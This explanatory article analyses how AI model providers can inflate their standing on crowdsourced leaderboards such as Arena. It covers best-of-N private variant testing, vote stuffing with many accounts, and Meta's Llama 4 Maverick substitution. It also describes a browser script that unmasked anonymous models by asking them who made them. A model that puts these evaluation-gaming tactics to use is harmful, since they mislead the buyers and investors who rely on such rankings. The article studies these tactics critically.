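# Dilution attacks on crowdsourced AI leaderboards and preference data

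## How votes become ranks, and what dilution means

A crowdsourced AI leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of its users, who read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. The largest is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. Its rankings matter commercially. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as credible evidence of quality. The company behind the site, then called LMArena, announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026.

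A dilution attack is an attempt to climb such a leaderboard by adding to it. A provider (a company or laboratory that enters models) can test more versions of a model, list more models, bring in more votes or collect more training data. Criticism of its models remains but counts for less because more favorable material surrounds it. How much less depends on how the leaderboard turns votes into ranks.

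### From a battle to a score

Arena collects votes through battles, in which a user types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair, vote for one answer, or declare a tie. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*).

Only votes cast before the models' names are revealed count toward the ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from a separate mode, in which users choose the two models by name, don't count. Some users try to get around the anonymity by asking a model its name. Arena filters out those conversations, which made up under 4 percent of votes according to a July 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Anyone can vote as often as they like, but the site picks the pairs of models. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper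 that introduced the design, describes the battles as "anonymous, randomized".

The simplest ranking would count each model's share of wins. That would flatter any model that happened to draw weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each entrant a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

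P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The odds in A's favor are therefore e^(a−b). They depend only on the gap between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. To find the strengths, a program searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the basic version, the fitted strengths give each model an expected number of wins equal to its actual number.

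Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the order of games affects the result. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced a move to the Bradley-Terry model in a December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), citing steadier ratings and precise confidence intervals.

The published Arena score is a Bradley-Terry strength converted to a more familiar scale. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls it purely cosmetic. The multiplier is 400 for strengths in base-10 logarithms and about 174 for the natural logarithms in the formula above. The odds of winning are 10 raised to the power of the lead divided by 400, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, and a 20-point lead gives odds of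 1.122 to 1, or a win rate of 52.9 percent.

Twenty points could move a leading model about seven places, because the top models have similar scores. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues noted that the first-place model beat the 20th-place model only 58 percent of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

### From a score to a rank

Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes and publishes a 95 percent confidence interval around it. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For a model with an even record against equal opponents, the margin is about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 3 after 50,000.

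*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed what that noise does to a ranking. The team, led from the AI company Cohere, entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points. The intervals overlapped, so the scores were statistically consistent, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

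Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's raw rank and rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. The model with the top raw rank is often tied with others by rank spread.

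Even the spread depends on assumptions. Singh and colleagues list three conditions for trusting a Bradley-Terry ranking. Strengths must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. A chain of battles must link every model to every other. And the votes must be an unbiased sample of how the models perform against each other.

Arena works on the last condition. Because some models appear in more battles than others, it gives more weight to the rarer pairings. Arena claims in its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that scores stay unbiased however often the site samples each model. It also looks for distortions in voting. In May 2026 it reported two in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.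 Arena added a term to the fit to account for each.

These corrections address bias that is visible in the vote records, such as bias linked to a model's side, its company, or its number of battles. They can't undo a provider's later choice of which results to publish, because that choice is made outside those records. Giving rare pairings a different weight also doesn't distinguish sincere votes from purchased ones.

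### Adding wins and deleting losses

Dilution means raising one's standing by adding favorable samples, or extra chances at a favorable result, to a pool that still contains other people's unfavorable judgments. Suppression means raising one's standing by removing, hiding or deterring such judgments.

Suppose a model has 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before listing a model, with 500 wins and 500 losses against opponents of equal strength. Its provider wants to raise its score by 20 points. If the opponents' scores are held fixed, the ratio of wins to losses has to rise from 1 to 1.122. The provider can achieve this by adding about 61 wins, for a total of 561, or by getting about 54 losses deleted, which leaves about 446. Either change raises the win rate to 52.9 percent and the score by the same 20 points.

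An auditor would see two different records, though. The additions leave all 500 losses in place, but 61 of the wins may not be real. With the deletions, every remaining vote is real and 54 are missing. A complete public log of votes would expose the deletions but would be much less useful for detecting the additions, because they would look like any other votes.

Adding wins and deleting losses both take more work in a larger pool. With 50,000 votes, split evenly, the same 20-point rise takes about 3,050 added wins or 2,720 deleted losses. That is still about six added wins per hundred existing votes, but fifty times the work needed with 1,000 votes. The rise is also more conspicuous, because 20 points is within the margin of error at 1,000 votes but far outside it at 50,000.

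Later honest votes also reduce the gain. If the provider adds its 61 wins early and the model then splits 49,000 further votes evenly, the advantage shrinks to less than half a point. By then, however, buyers may already have seen the inflated score during launch week.

### Older names for the same tactics

"Dilution attack" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Research on online reputation, much of it about marketplaces such as eBay, has older terms for rating manipulation. Chrysanthos Dellarocas distinguished ballot stuffing, in which a seller arranges unfairly high ratings for itself, from bad-mouthing, in which it arranges unfairly low ratings for a competitor. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru call much the same pair "self-promoting" and "slandering" in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists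 ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing as a single threat, in which attackers collude to push a reputation up or down.

Ballot stuffing is the simplest form of dilution. Bad-mouthing is also dilution rather than suppression, because it adds false judgments and removes none. The older terms, ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing, differ in whose reputation the false ratings affect, while dilution and suppression differ in whether material is added to the pool or removed from it. On a leaderboard of battles, one dishonest vote for A over B is both ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing, since it raises A and lowers B.

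Critics of Arena have used narrower terms than "dilution attack". Singh and colleagues write about selective disclosure, and Hays and colleagues about strategic candidacy, the practice of choosing which and how many models to enter. "Dilution" is a useful name for what these practices share with vote-stuffing. "Attack" fits less well because it suggests a break-in, while Arena's written rules let providers test several variants of a model before release, and a provider may honestly want to know which one people prefer. Arena argues that AI companies have always compared many variations privately, and that testing them on its site lets the public take part.

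### What a provider can add

Private variants are unreleased versions of a model that a provider tests on the leaderboard under anonymous labels. Each variant gets its own noisy score. A provider that tests N variants and publishes only the top scorer uses a best-of-N strategy. The published score will tend to be too high, even if every vote is sincere and every pairing random, because the expected maximum of several noisy scores is greater than the expected value of any one of them. According to Singh and colleagues, this strategy breaks the assumption of an unbiased sample. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

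Public entries are released models, each with its own line on the leaderboard. A provider can list several close variants of one model, or clones (identical or nearly identical copies), which gives it several chances at a high rank.

In the 1,000-vote example, a provider, or an enthusiast acting for it, adds votes that count as wins for one model. The votes may come from recruits or from one person using many accounts (called Sybil identities in the security literature). This method requires votes that don't reflect the quality of the answers, and voters who can work out which anonymous answer came from the favored model.

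Training data affects ranks less directly. Arena's battles produce preference data, records of which of two answers people preferred, and Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their providers. A provider with more of this data can train its next model toward the prompts that Arena's users write and the answers they like. A private variant can therefore give its provider both a chance at a high score and more training data.

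Of the four routes, training data fits the definition of dilution least well, because training changes the model, which then wins more battles. The other three improve a provider's standing without making any model better. The score alone can't show whether the trained model also gives better answers to people who never visit Arena.

### When a provider hides its own weak results

Suppose a provider tests five private variants, publishes the one with the best score and withdraws the rest. Under Arena's policy, the provider receives results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a variant before its rating has stabilized. The other four sets of results never become public, which looks like suppression.

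Privately testing five variants and publishing only the best is better described as dilution, because every vote on the published model still counts, including its losses. Had the provider published all five, the best one would have kept nearly the same score and the same luck. The advantage came from the four extra chances, and hiding the other four variants added little. The analysis by Hays and colleagues supports this reading, because in their setting providers can gain by entering more models even though there is no private testing and every entry is public.

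Hiding the losing entries does a different kind of harm because it leaves readers with no way to discount the winner's score. If they could see five similar entries with scattered scores, they might suspect that the top one got lucky.

The answer is less certain when the variants are identical. If Cohere had published only the copy that scored 1,069, the votes behind the other copy's 1,052 would have been votes on the same model, and dropping them would effectively have been suppression. A fair estimate would pool both sets of votes and come out near 1,060. However, Arena scores entries rather than the underlying models, and each entry's own record would have been complete. The nearest established term is whitewashing, which Hoffman and colleagues use for abandoning an identity with a damaged reputation and returning under a new one. The term fits a provider that resubmits a failed variant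 under a new label, but it fits five parallel tests poorly because none of the five variants starts with a bad record.

Suppression in the strict sense would mean deleting some of the battles the published model lost, or stopping its evaluation when the early votes went badly. Arena rules out stopping an evaluation early for public models. Once testing begins, it will not pause or end the process, and it will release the score.

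### Why the best rank is the one that pays

Extra chances help a provider mainly because leaderboards rank individual models instead of averaging each provider's models. Someone looking for the best model starts at the top of the list, and a provider's weaker entries further down don't make its strongest one look worse.

Hays and colleagues assume that a provider might care about many lists, such as those of all models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), or models below a certain price or response time. The provider receives a payoff for each list on which one of its models comes first, in proportion to how much that list matters to it. Every lower rank, including last, has a payoff of zero. This helps explain why a provider would enter a model that is plainly weaker than its flagship. In August 2025, OpenAI released several open-weight models that were weaker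 than its closed ones. These later appeared on Arena, where they could compete for first place among open models.

A provider can improve its chance of ranking first by entering more models. If two providers each enter one model, and the models are equally strong and receive the same number of votes, each provider has an even chance of coming first. If one provider adds a second model of the same strength, it has two of the three equal entries, and its chance rises to two in three, although its average strength hasn't changed. Adding a weaker variant can also help. With 1,000 votes each, a variant whose true strength is 20 points lower will outscore the better one about one time in ten.

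Assuming that only first place has value is a simplification, but it identifies where the incentive is strongest. Fifth place surely has some value to a small company, and a long run of weak releases might hurt a large company's reputation. In the analysis by Hays and colleagues, an additional copy helps when the model has a real but uncertain chance of leading a list that its provider cares about. With a few thousand votes per model, an additional copy does little for a model 100 points ahead, which doesn't need luck to lead, or for one 100 points behind, which is very unlikely to get enough of it.

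## Testing many private variants and publishing the best

Near the end of development, a provider usually has several versions of a new model, each better at some tasks than at others, and has to choose one to release. A provider using a best-of-N strategy lets Arena's voters make that choice.

The winning score will usually be higher than that of a variant picked at random, both because Arena's voters prefer some variants to others and because every score contains noise. As new votes come in after release, the part of the lead that came from luck tends to disappear, while the part that came from quality remains. Arena and its critics disagree sharply about how many points best-of-N testing is worth, and much of the disagreement arises because their estimates include different mixtures of quality and luck.

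### How much luck adds

Suppose that all the variants are identical, so that only noise separates their scores. The amount of noise depends on the number of votes. Against an opponent of equal strength, each vote is a coin toss, and after n votes the share of wins has a typical error of 0.5/√n. Near even odds, a small change in the win rate corresponds to a change four times as large in Bradley-Terry strength, so the strength has a typical error of 2/√n. One unit of strength is worth about 174 points on Arena's scale, which gives

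standard error ≈ 347/√n points

The standard error is the typical error that comes from limited voting. It is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The formula, which Singh and colleagues also derive in an appendix, assumes evenly matched opponents. Lopsided matches provide less information about a model's strength, so a variant that often faces much weaker or much stronger models has a larger standard error.

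A provider that tests two identical variants and publishes the higher score overstates their true strength by about 0.56 standard errors on average. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and two independent draws from a bell curve lie 1.13 standard errors apart on average.

Calculating the gain for larger numbers of variants takes a computer, but the reasoning is similar. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score falls below x. The chance that all N scores fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller, so each added variant makes a high maximum more likely. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that any kind of noise produces some upward bias. For bell-curve noise, the gains are as follows.

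| Identical variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors above true strength | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Ten variants give a gain of 1.54 standard errors, and another 40 add only 0.71. Quadrupling the votes per variant halves the gain, whatever the number of variants.

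Meta tested 27 variants before Llama 4. If 27 identical variants each received 1,000 votes, the highest score among them would on average be about 22 points above their true strength, enough to move a leading model up about seven places. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the gain is about 14 points. Arena and its critics have both worked out this second case, but Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points because they approximate the expected maximum as √(2 ln N), which is always too high. For 50 variants, it gives 2.80 standard errors instead of 2.25.

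The published confidence interval does not account for this. A 95 percent interval is designed for a single score that was not picked from several, and it misses the true strength one time in 20. If the provider publishes the best of 27 identical variants, the whole interval lies above the true strength about half the time, because each variant has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring that high and only one of them needs to.

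### When the variants really differ

Identical variants are a useful limiting case, but a provider has little reason to test them except to exploit noise. Singh and colleagues consider it more realistic that variants differ, because developers change the training data, the settings or the random starting point. In their model, the true strengths of a provider's variants follow a bell curve around the family's average, and voting noise is added on top. If σ_true is the spread of the true strengths and σ_noise is the standard error, the winner's expected lead over the family average is

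m × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where m is the number of standard errors from the table (2.25 for 50 variants).

The winner's lead over the family average comes partly from real quality and partly from luck. If both are normally distributed, the two parts are proportional to σ_true² and σ_noise². With 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a σ_true of 20 points, the winner should lead by about 47 points, about 43 from quality and 4 from luck. Singh and colleagues put the lead at about 56 in this case, again because they use a looser approximation.

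| Spread of true strengths | Winner's lead over family average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 30 points | 69 | 66 | 3 |

As the variants become more diverse, the winner's lead grows, but the part due to luck shrinks. If the variants are identical, the luckiest one always wins. The best variant usually wins when they differ widely, whether its luck was good or bad.

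The selection bias, meaning the part of the winner's score that comes from luck, is therefore largest when the variants barely differ in how much voters like them. A provider that enters 50 near-copies gets a small boost that is almost entirely luck, while one that enters 50 distinct candidates gets a large boost that is almost entirely real, in that Arena's voters would go on preferring the winning model.

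### How a weaker family overtakes a stronger one

Singh and colleagues simulated two providers, A and B. A's models are weaker on average than B's, though the two families overlap. A tests many variants on Arena and publishes the best, while B, which doesn't know about private testing, submits a single model. A's published model can then rank above B's.

Suppose B's family is 20 points stronger on average, the true strengths in both families have a spread of 20 points, and every variant gets 3,000 votes. If each provider submits one variant at random, A's model scores higher about 25 percent of the time. If A instead tests ten variants and publishes the best, its model scores higher about 69 percent of the time.

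The ranking is mostly correct here. A's winner scores on average 32 points above its family average, and 29 of those points reflect real strength. That makes it about 9 points stronger than the typical model from B, so someone who picks A's model based on the leaderboard gets, on average, the one that Arena's voters prefer. B has better candidates overall but lost because it released one without finding out which was best. If B also tested ten, it would regain its 20-point advantage.

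If the variants were identical, the same reversal would be an error, because A's model would still be weaker than B's. Suppose B's one model is 5 points stronger than A's, and A enters ten copies. With 3,000 votes per entry, a single copy would outscore B's model about 29 percent of the time, but the best of the ten would do so about 74 percent of the time.

Luck can reverse only small gaps in score. Publishing the best of ten identical copies, each with 3,000 votes, gains about 10 points, so it rarely overcomes a lead of 30. A provider that wants a much larger gain has to test variants that differ, because gains from real differences are not limited in this way.

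### The simulations and Arena's reply

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* plotted the best score a provider could expect as it tested more private variants. The gain reached about 100 points. Arena replied to the whole paper and published a technical note on the plot, *Feedback on Figure 7*.

Arena objected that the plot had nothing to do with its leaderboard. The simulation drew scores from bell curves with a mean of 1,200 and plotted the highest, without simulating battles or fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The size of the gain therefore depended on the width of the curves, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

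The objection to the width was sound. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a provider would need their scores to have a spread of about 65 points. Only 56 points separated first place from 20th on the whole leaderboard in March 2026, and candidates for a single release seem unlikely to usually differ so much.

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues replaced the earlier simulation with one that generates battles, estimates scores with a Bradley-Terry model, and resamples the votes to get confidence intervals. The new simulation yields a gain of about 50 points from 20 non-identical variants, but the summary of findings in the same version still lists about 100 points from ten. The two figures can't come from the same curve, because testing more variants must produce a larger gain. The higher figure is probably left over from the earlier plot, since the lower one appears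 in both the description of the simulation and the appendix that explains it.

The abstract of the version that Singh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, gives no figure for the simulated gain. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues include the simulation of two providers but mention neither 50 nor 100 points, so these later presentations don't settle which figure is right. The 50-point figure is better supported, though it too depends on an assumption about how much variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points, and with 3,000 votes per variant, nearly all of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

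Arena also ran its own simulation. Using real leaderboard data, it entered many identical submissions and estimated their Bradley-Terry scores from a finite number of votes. Arena reports that the best submission gained about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the bias grows in proportion to √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n the number of battles. Arena calls the effect tiny because M is at most 50 and n is at least 3,000.

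The formula in the previous sections gives 14 points for that case, a little more than Arena found. Ties could explain the difference. The formula treats every vote as a win or a loss, but counting ties as half a win makes the results less variable. If a third of the votes were ties, the expected gain would fall to about 12 points.

Arena's choice of 3,000 votes somewhat favors its case. In its reply, Arena says it had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the expected gain from 50 identical variants is about 17 points.

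For identical variants, Singh and colleagues put the bias at 17.7 points, Arena puts it at 11, and the exact calculation for evenly matched opponents gives 14. These differences are small, and Singh and colleagues agree that the bias in this case disappears as votes accumulate. They consider identical variants unrealistic and include them only for completeness, while Arena regards them as the only case that measures bias.

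Singh and colleagues and Arena use different baselines. Singh and colleagues compare the winner's score with the average of its family, which counts everything the provider gains by testing. Arena uses the winner's true strength as the baseline, so it counts only the part of the gain that misleads readers about the published model. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the simulation conflates the two, and that helping to choose the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

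The two sides measure different things, the gain from choosing the best variant and the error in its published score, and either number is misleading when used for the other. Suppose a provider gains 50 points by testing 20 variants and publishing the best. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of those points would be luck, and the published model's score would fall by about 3 points as fresh votes came in. Singh and colleagues call all 50 points bias, which suggests that the score would be much less accurate than it would be. They also write that selection bias persists even with unlimited votes when variants differ. With unlimited votes, the best variant would still lead the others, but its score would no longer be inflated by luck.

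Arena's 11 points are just as misleading as a measure of what private testing is worth to a provider, because they reflect only the gain from luck among identical variants. Testing 50 distinct variants could easily be worth 50 points, enough to move a model through much of the top of the leaderboard. When Arena says the effect is an order of magnitude smaller than claimed, it is comparing a gain from luck alone with a gain from luck and quality together.

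### Two tests on the live leaderboard

Neither simulation could show how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of other providers' private variants, so in March 2025 they ran two tests with Cohere's own Aya-Vision models, which answer questions about images. They entered the variants on Arena's leaderboard for such models and limited each comparison to two variants to avoid using too much of the voters' time.

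The first test used two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One copy scored 1,069, with a 95 percent interval that extended 19 points on one side and 23 on the other. The second copy scored 1,052, with margins of 21 and 22 points.

Arena objected that the paper at first omitted these intervals, although Arena had supplied them. It pointed out that the intervals overlap and said it saw no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ. (Arena's reply gives the lower score as 1,054 and the higher score's margin as 27 points, but these differences don't affect the argument.) Singh and colleagues added the intervals to the May version.

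Arena was right that the gap is ordinary noise. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, which is normal for roughly 1,000 votes. With errors of that size, two identical models will score 12 points apart on average, and 17 or more points apart about one time in four.

The order of the models still changed. The four models between the copies scored 1,054 to 1,067, all within both copies' intervals. A careful reader would have treated all six entries as roughly level, but someone looking only at the ranking would have put one copy well ahead of the other.

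The overlap therefore doesn't answer the criticism. It would be a good reply if the claim were that the copies differed in quality, but Singh and colleagues deliberately made them identical. Best-of-N testing exploits noise that fits inside a confidence interval, which is enough to move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking. If Cohere had kept only the better copy, it would have gained about 8 points over the average of the two, compared with an expected gain of 6. This result is consistent with the theory, though one pair can't confirm it.

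The second test used two versions of Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly better on a different set of benchmarks. One scored 1,097, with margins of 29 and 25 points, and the other scored 1,059, with margins of 18 and 23. Nine models ranked between them, including the much smaller Aya-Vision-8B, which finished 10 points above the lower-scoring 32B version.

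These intervals overlap too, but the overlap is a poor guide to whether the variants differ. Two independent errors rarely both reach their limits in opposite directions, so the margin for a difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. Averaging the upper and lower margins gives 27 points for one variant and about 20 for the other. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a margin of about 34 points for the difference. The measured gap was 38 points, so the true gap was probably between 4 and 72. Arena's voters therefore probably preferred one variant, but the size of that preference is unclear.

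Some of the 38-point gap was probably luck. If variants of this kind typically have a true spread of 20 points, the best estimate of the real gap is about 28. Singh and colleagues also describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the two models obtained. If that means they picked the moment when the scores were furthest apart, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than this calculation suggests.

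Even so, this is the most informative result in the dispute, because it is the only direct evidence of how much a provider's finalists can differ. Taken at face value, a gap of 38 points between two random variants implies a spread of over 30 points, somewhat more than the simulated gain of 50 points requires. A single pair can't establish a typical spread, but this one makes the assumption behind the May simulation look plausible, whereas the assumption behind the 100-point plot was never plausible.

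### Whether choosing the best variant is gaming

Arena defends private testing on principle as well as with numbers. It writes, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." It argues that providers and the public both benefit when a provider learns early which of its variants people prefer. It also maintains that any non-trivial rise in score must come from substantial improvements to the model.

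The arithmetic supports much of this. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone adds about 14 points to the score of the best of 50, so a much larger gain must come mainly from voters preferring that variant. But "improvements" overstates it, because choosing the best of several finished variants doesn't make any of them better.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised by the scale of the testing. He wrote that if vendors can submit dozens of models and pick the highest scorers, it is no wonder that they fill the top of the chart. He called it "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard". That description clearly fits a provider that enters many near-identical variants and publishes the one that scored highest by chance. When a provider tests distinct candidates, the published model really does beat the others in battles, so the practice needs some other fault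 to count as gaming.

Singh and colleagues offer one such reason. Choosing a final model usually means compromising among many evaluations, because each candidate is good at different things. A clear lead on Arena can tip the choice toward the candidate that suits Arena. The real part of that lead applies only to the people who vote there and the prompts they write. Singh and colleagues note that these users lean toward developers and that Arena cut prompts off at 12,000 characters. A company that wants a model to summarize long contracts might have been better served by a variant that came third.

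Whether this does any harm depends on what the provider gives up. Cohere's two 32B finalists were close on its internal measures, so choosing the one that scored 1,097 would have sacrificed little performance elsewhere and given Arena's users a model they liked more. That would be an ordinary and sensible use of a benchmark. It would be harmful to release a variant for the sake of its rank if it were noticeably worse at coding or more prone to factual errors. Distinguishing between the two situations requires results from tests other than Arena.

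Unequal testing also raises a separate fairness problem. In the example of the two families, provider A deserved its place in a ranking of models because its published model was stronger on average, but it didn't deserve to be thought the better developer. An investor who used the ranking to judge which company trains better models would be misled, since A's position is partly due to its making ten attempts while the other provider made one. Arena replies that any provider may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. That would answer the complaint if all providers knew about the option and could use it to a similar extent, which Singh and colleagues dispute.

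Arena's defense also depends on people being able to use the variant that won the votes. Singh and colleagues observe that nothing guaranteed that a model on the public leaderboard matched the version the provider offered to customers. If the two differ, customers don't get whatever real advantage, beyond luck, put the tested variant at the top.

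## What was documented on Chatbot Arena in 2025

In April 2025, Meta entered one version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena and released a different version to the public. A little over three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published their count of private variants, which showed that Meta had far more than anyone else. The two findings concern different faults, although people often discuss them as one scandal. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

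### The Llama 4 Maverick launch

Meta released two open-weight models on Saturday, April 5, the small Scout and the mid-size Maverick. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." That score put the experimental version second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

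The wording was accurate but easy to misread. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first wrote that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction when he learned that the ranked model wasn't the one Meta had released. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that researchers found in Meta's documentation that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality". The site listed it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that also did well on Arena.

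Arena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8. It wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, with the prompts, answers and votes.

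Those battles gave some idea of what voters liked. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth when Arena applied style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

The downloadable version did much worse, ranking 32nd by April 12 without style control. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. If length and formatting had been the experimental version's only advantages, it should probably have dropped more than three places under style control. Voters may also have liked its tone, which is harder to adjust for.

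The drop of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model many people used for real work. Al-Dahle also said that services running Llama 4 would need several days to get their setups right, so the released model could have lost some early votes. The ranking does show that Arena's voters liked the experimental version considerably more than the one they could download.

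### A different model under the same name

Meta's handling of Maverick is best called substitution, because Meta advertised one model's score and released a different model. Substitution doesn't require private testing. Meta could have tuned a single chat version, entered it once, and still advertised a score that the released model couldn't match. Dilution can also occur without substitution, as when a provider tests 20 variants and releases the winner unchanged.

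A leaderboard can expose a substitution just by testing the released model, as Arena did within a week. Retesting the released model does less against dilution, because new votes remove only the part of the winner's score that came from luck.

Meta acknowledged the substitution, but it is less certain whether Meta also picked the experimental Maverick as the best of many variants. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants in the months before the launch, and the "03-26" in the model's label, if it is a date, falls near the end of that period. But they didn't see the variants' scores or connect any of the anonymous labels to the entry that scored 1,417. A company that tested so many variants would probably have used the results to choose which one to advertise, but this is an inference. The fall to 32nd place doesn't support it, because the switch of models would explain the fall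 even if Meta hadn't picked the best variant.

The Verge wrote that Meta's entry wasn't explicitly against Arena's rules. heise online agreed in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and noted that Meta had correctly labeled the model "Experimental" but hadn't warned that the freely available model might score differently.

LMArena later wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. But the experimental Maverick had a public score, and Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it. LMArena seems not to have checked that it was ranking the model Meta was about to release.

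Similar complaints arise about benchmarks that involve no voting. Reiter (2025), a researcher who writes about AI evaluation, described a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. Alejandro Cuadron ran the test on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had changed the test setup in ways that were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Here the test differed, whereas in the Maverick case the model did, but in both cases readers compared numbers that didn't measure the same thing.

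### Counting the private variants

Arena left private battles out of the data it released, so outsiders couldn't look up how many variants each provider had tested. Singh and colleagues collected their own sample with a script that controlled a web browser. It took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day.

In each battle the script first asked both models who they were, sometimes telling them to give only their name and who had trained them. It then asked a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote the site displayed the two models' labels. A label that matched no public model, such as "kronus" or "gremlin", indicated a private variant, and the answer to the first question usually identified the provider. The model labeled kronus, for instance, replied that it was Llama, trained by Meta. Because Arena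 discards votes from conversations in which models reveal their identity, the sampling should not have affected the rankings.

The researchers also collected about 500 battles from the leaderboard for models that answer questions about images, between March 9 and March 28. Together the two samples gave these counts:

| Provider | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Total with the vision leaderboard |
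|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 1 each |
| Academic laboratories | 0 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues used Cohere's private variants in their study to measure the potential benefit of private testing. They say Cohere had never tested a private variant on Arena before the study.

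The researchers could not assign another 14 private models to a provider because the models' responses did not identify them clearly enough. These unassigned models and the gaps in the sampling make the counts for individual providers more likely to be too low than too high. A variant that appeared in one battle out of a hundred had about a 78 percent chance of appearing in a day's sample of 150, so the script would rarely have missed one that stayed on the site for several sampled days. But 5,864 battles amount to only about 39 days at that rate, so the script could have missed a variant that was added and removed between collections.

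Singh and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model who made it is an imperfect method. A model that another company had built on top of Llama might well name Meta. Several entries in the sample identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models but belonged to Arena's own research on routers, which pass each prompt to the model that seems likely to answer it best. The researchers recognized these entries from their labels and left them out of the comparison.

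The evidence for Meta's 27 variants is stronger for some than for others. Seventeen gave answers identifying them as Meta's at least ten times each, and kronus did so 73 times. The other ten did so fewer than ten times, and two of them only once. Seven of those ten were labeled unicorn-engine-1 through unicorn-engine-7 and gave nearly the same answer, so they very likely came from one provider. The researchers published every label with sample answers and invited providers to correct mistakes. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the paper's figures but not this one, which is a fairly good sign that 27 is about right.

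### What 27 variants could mean

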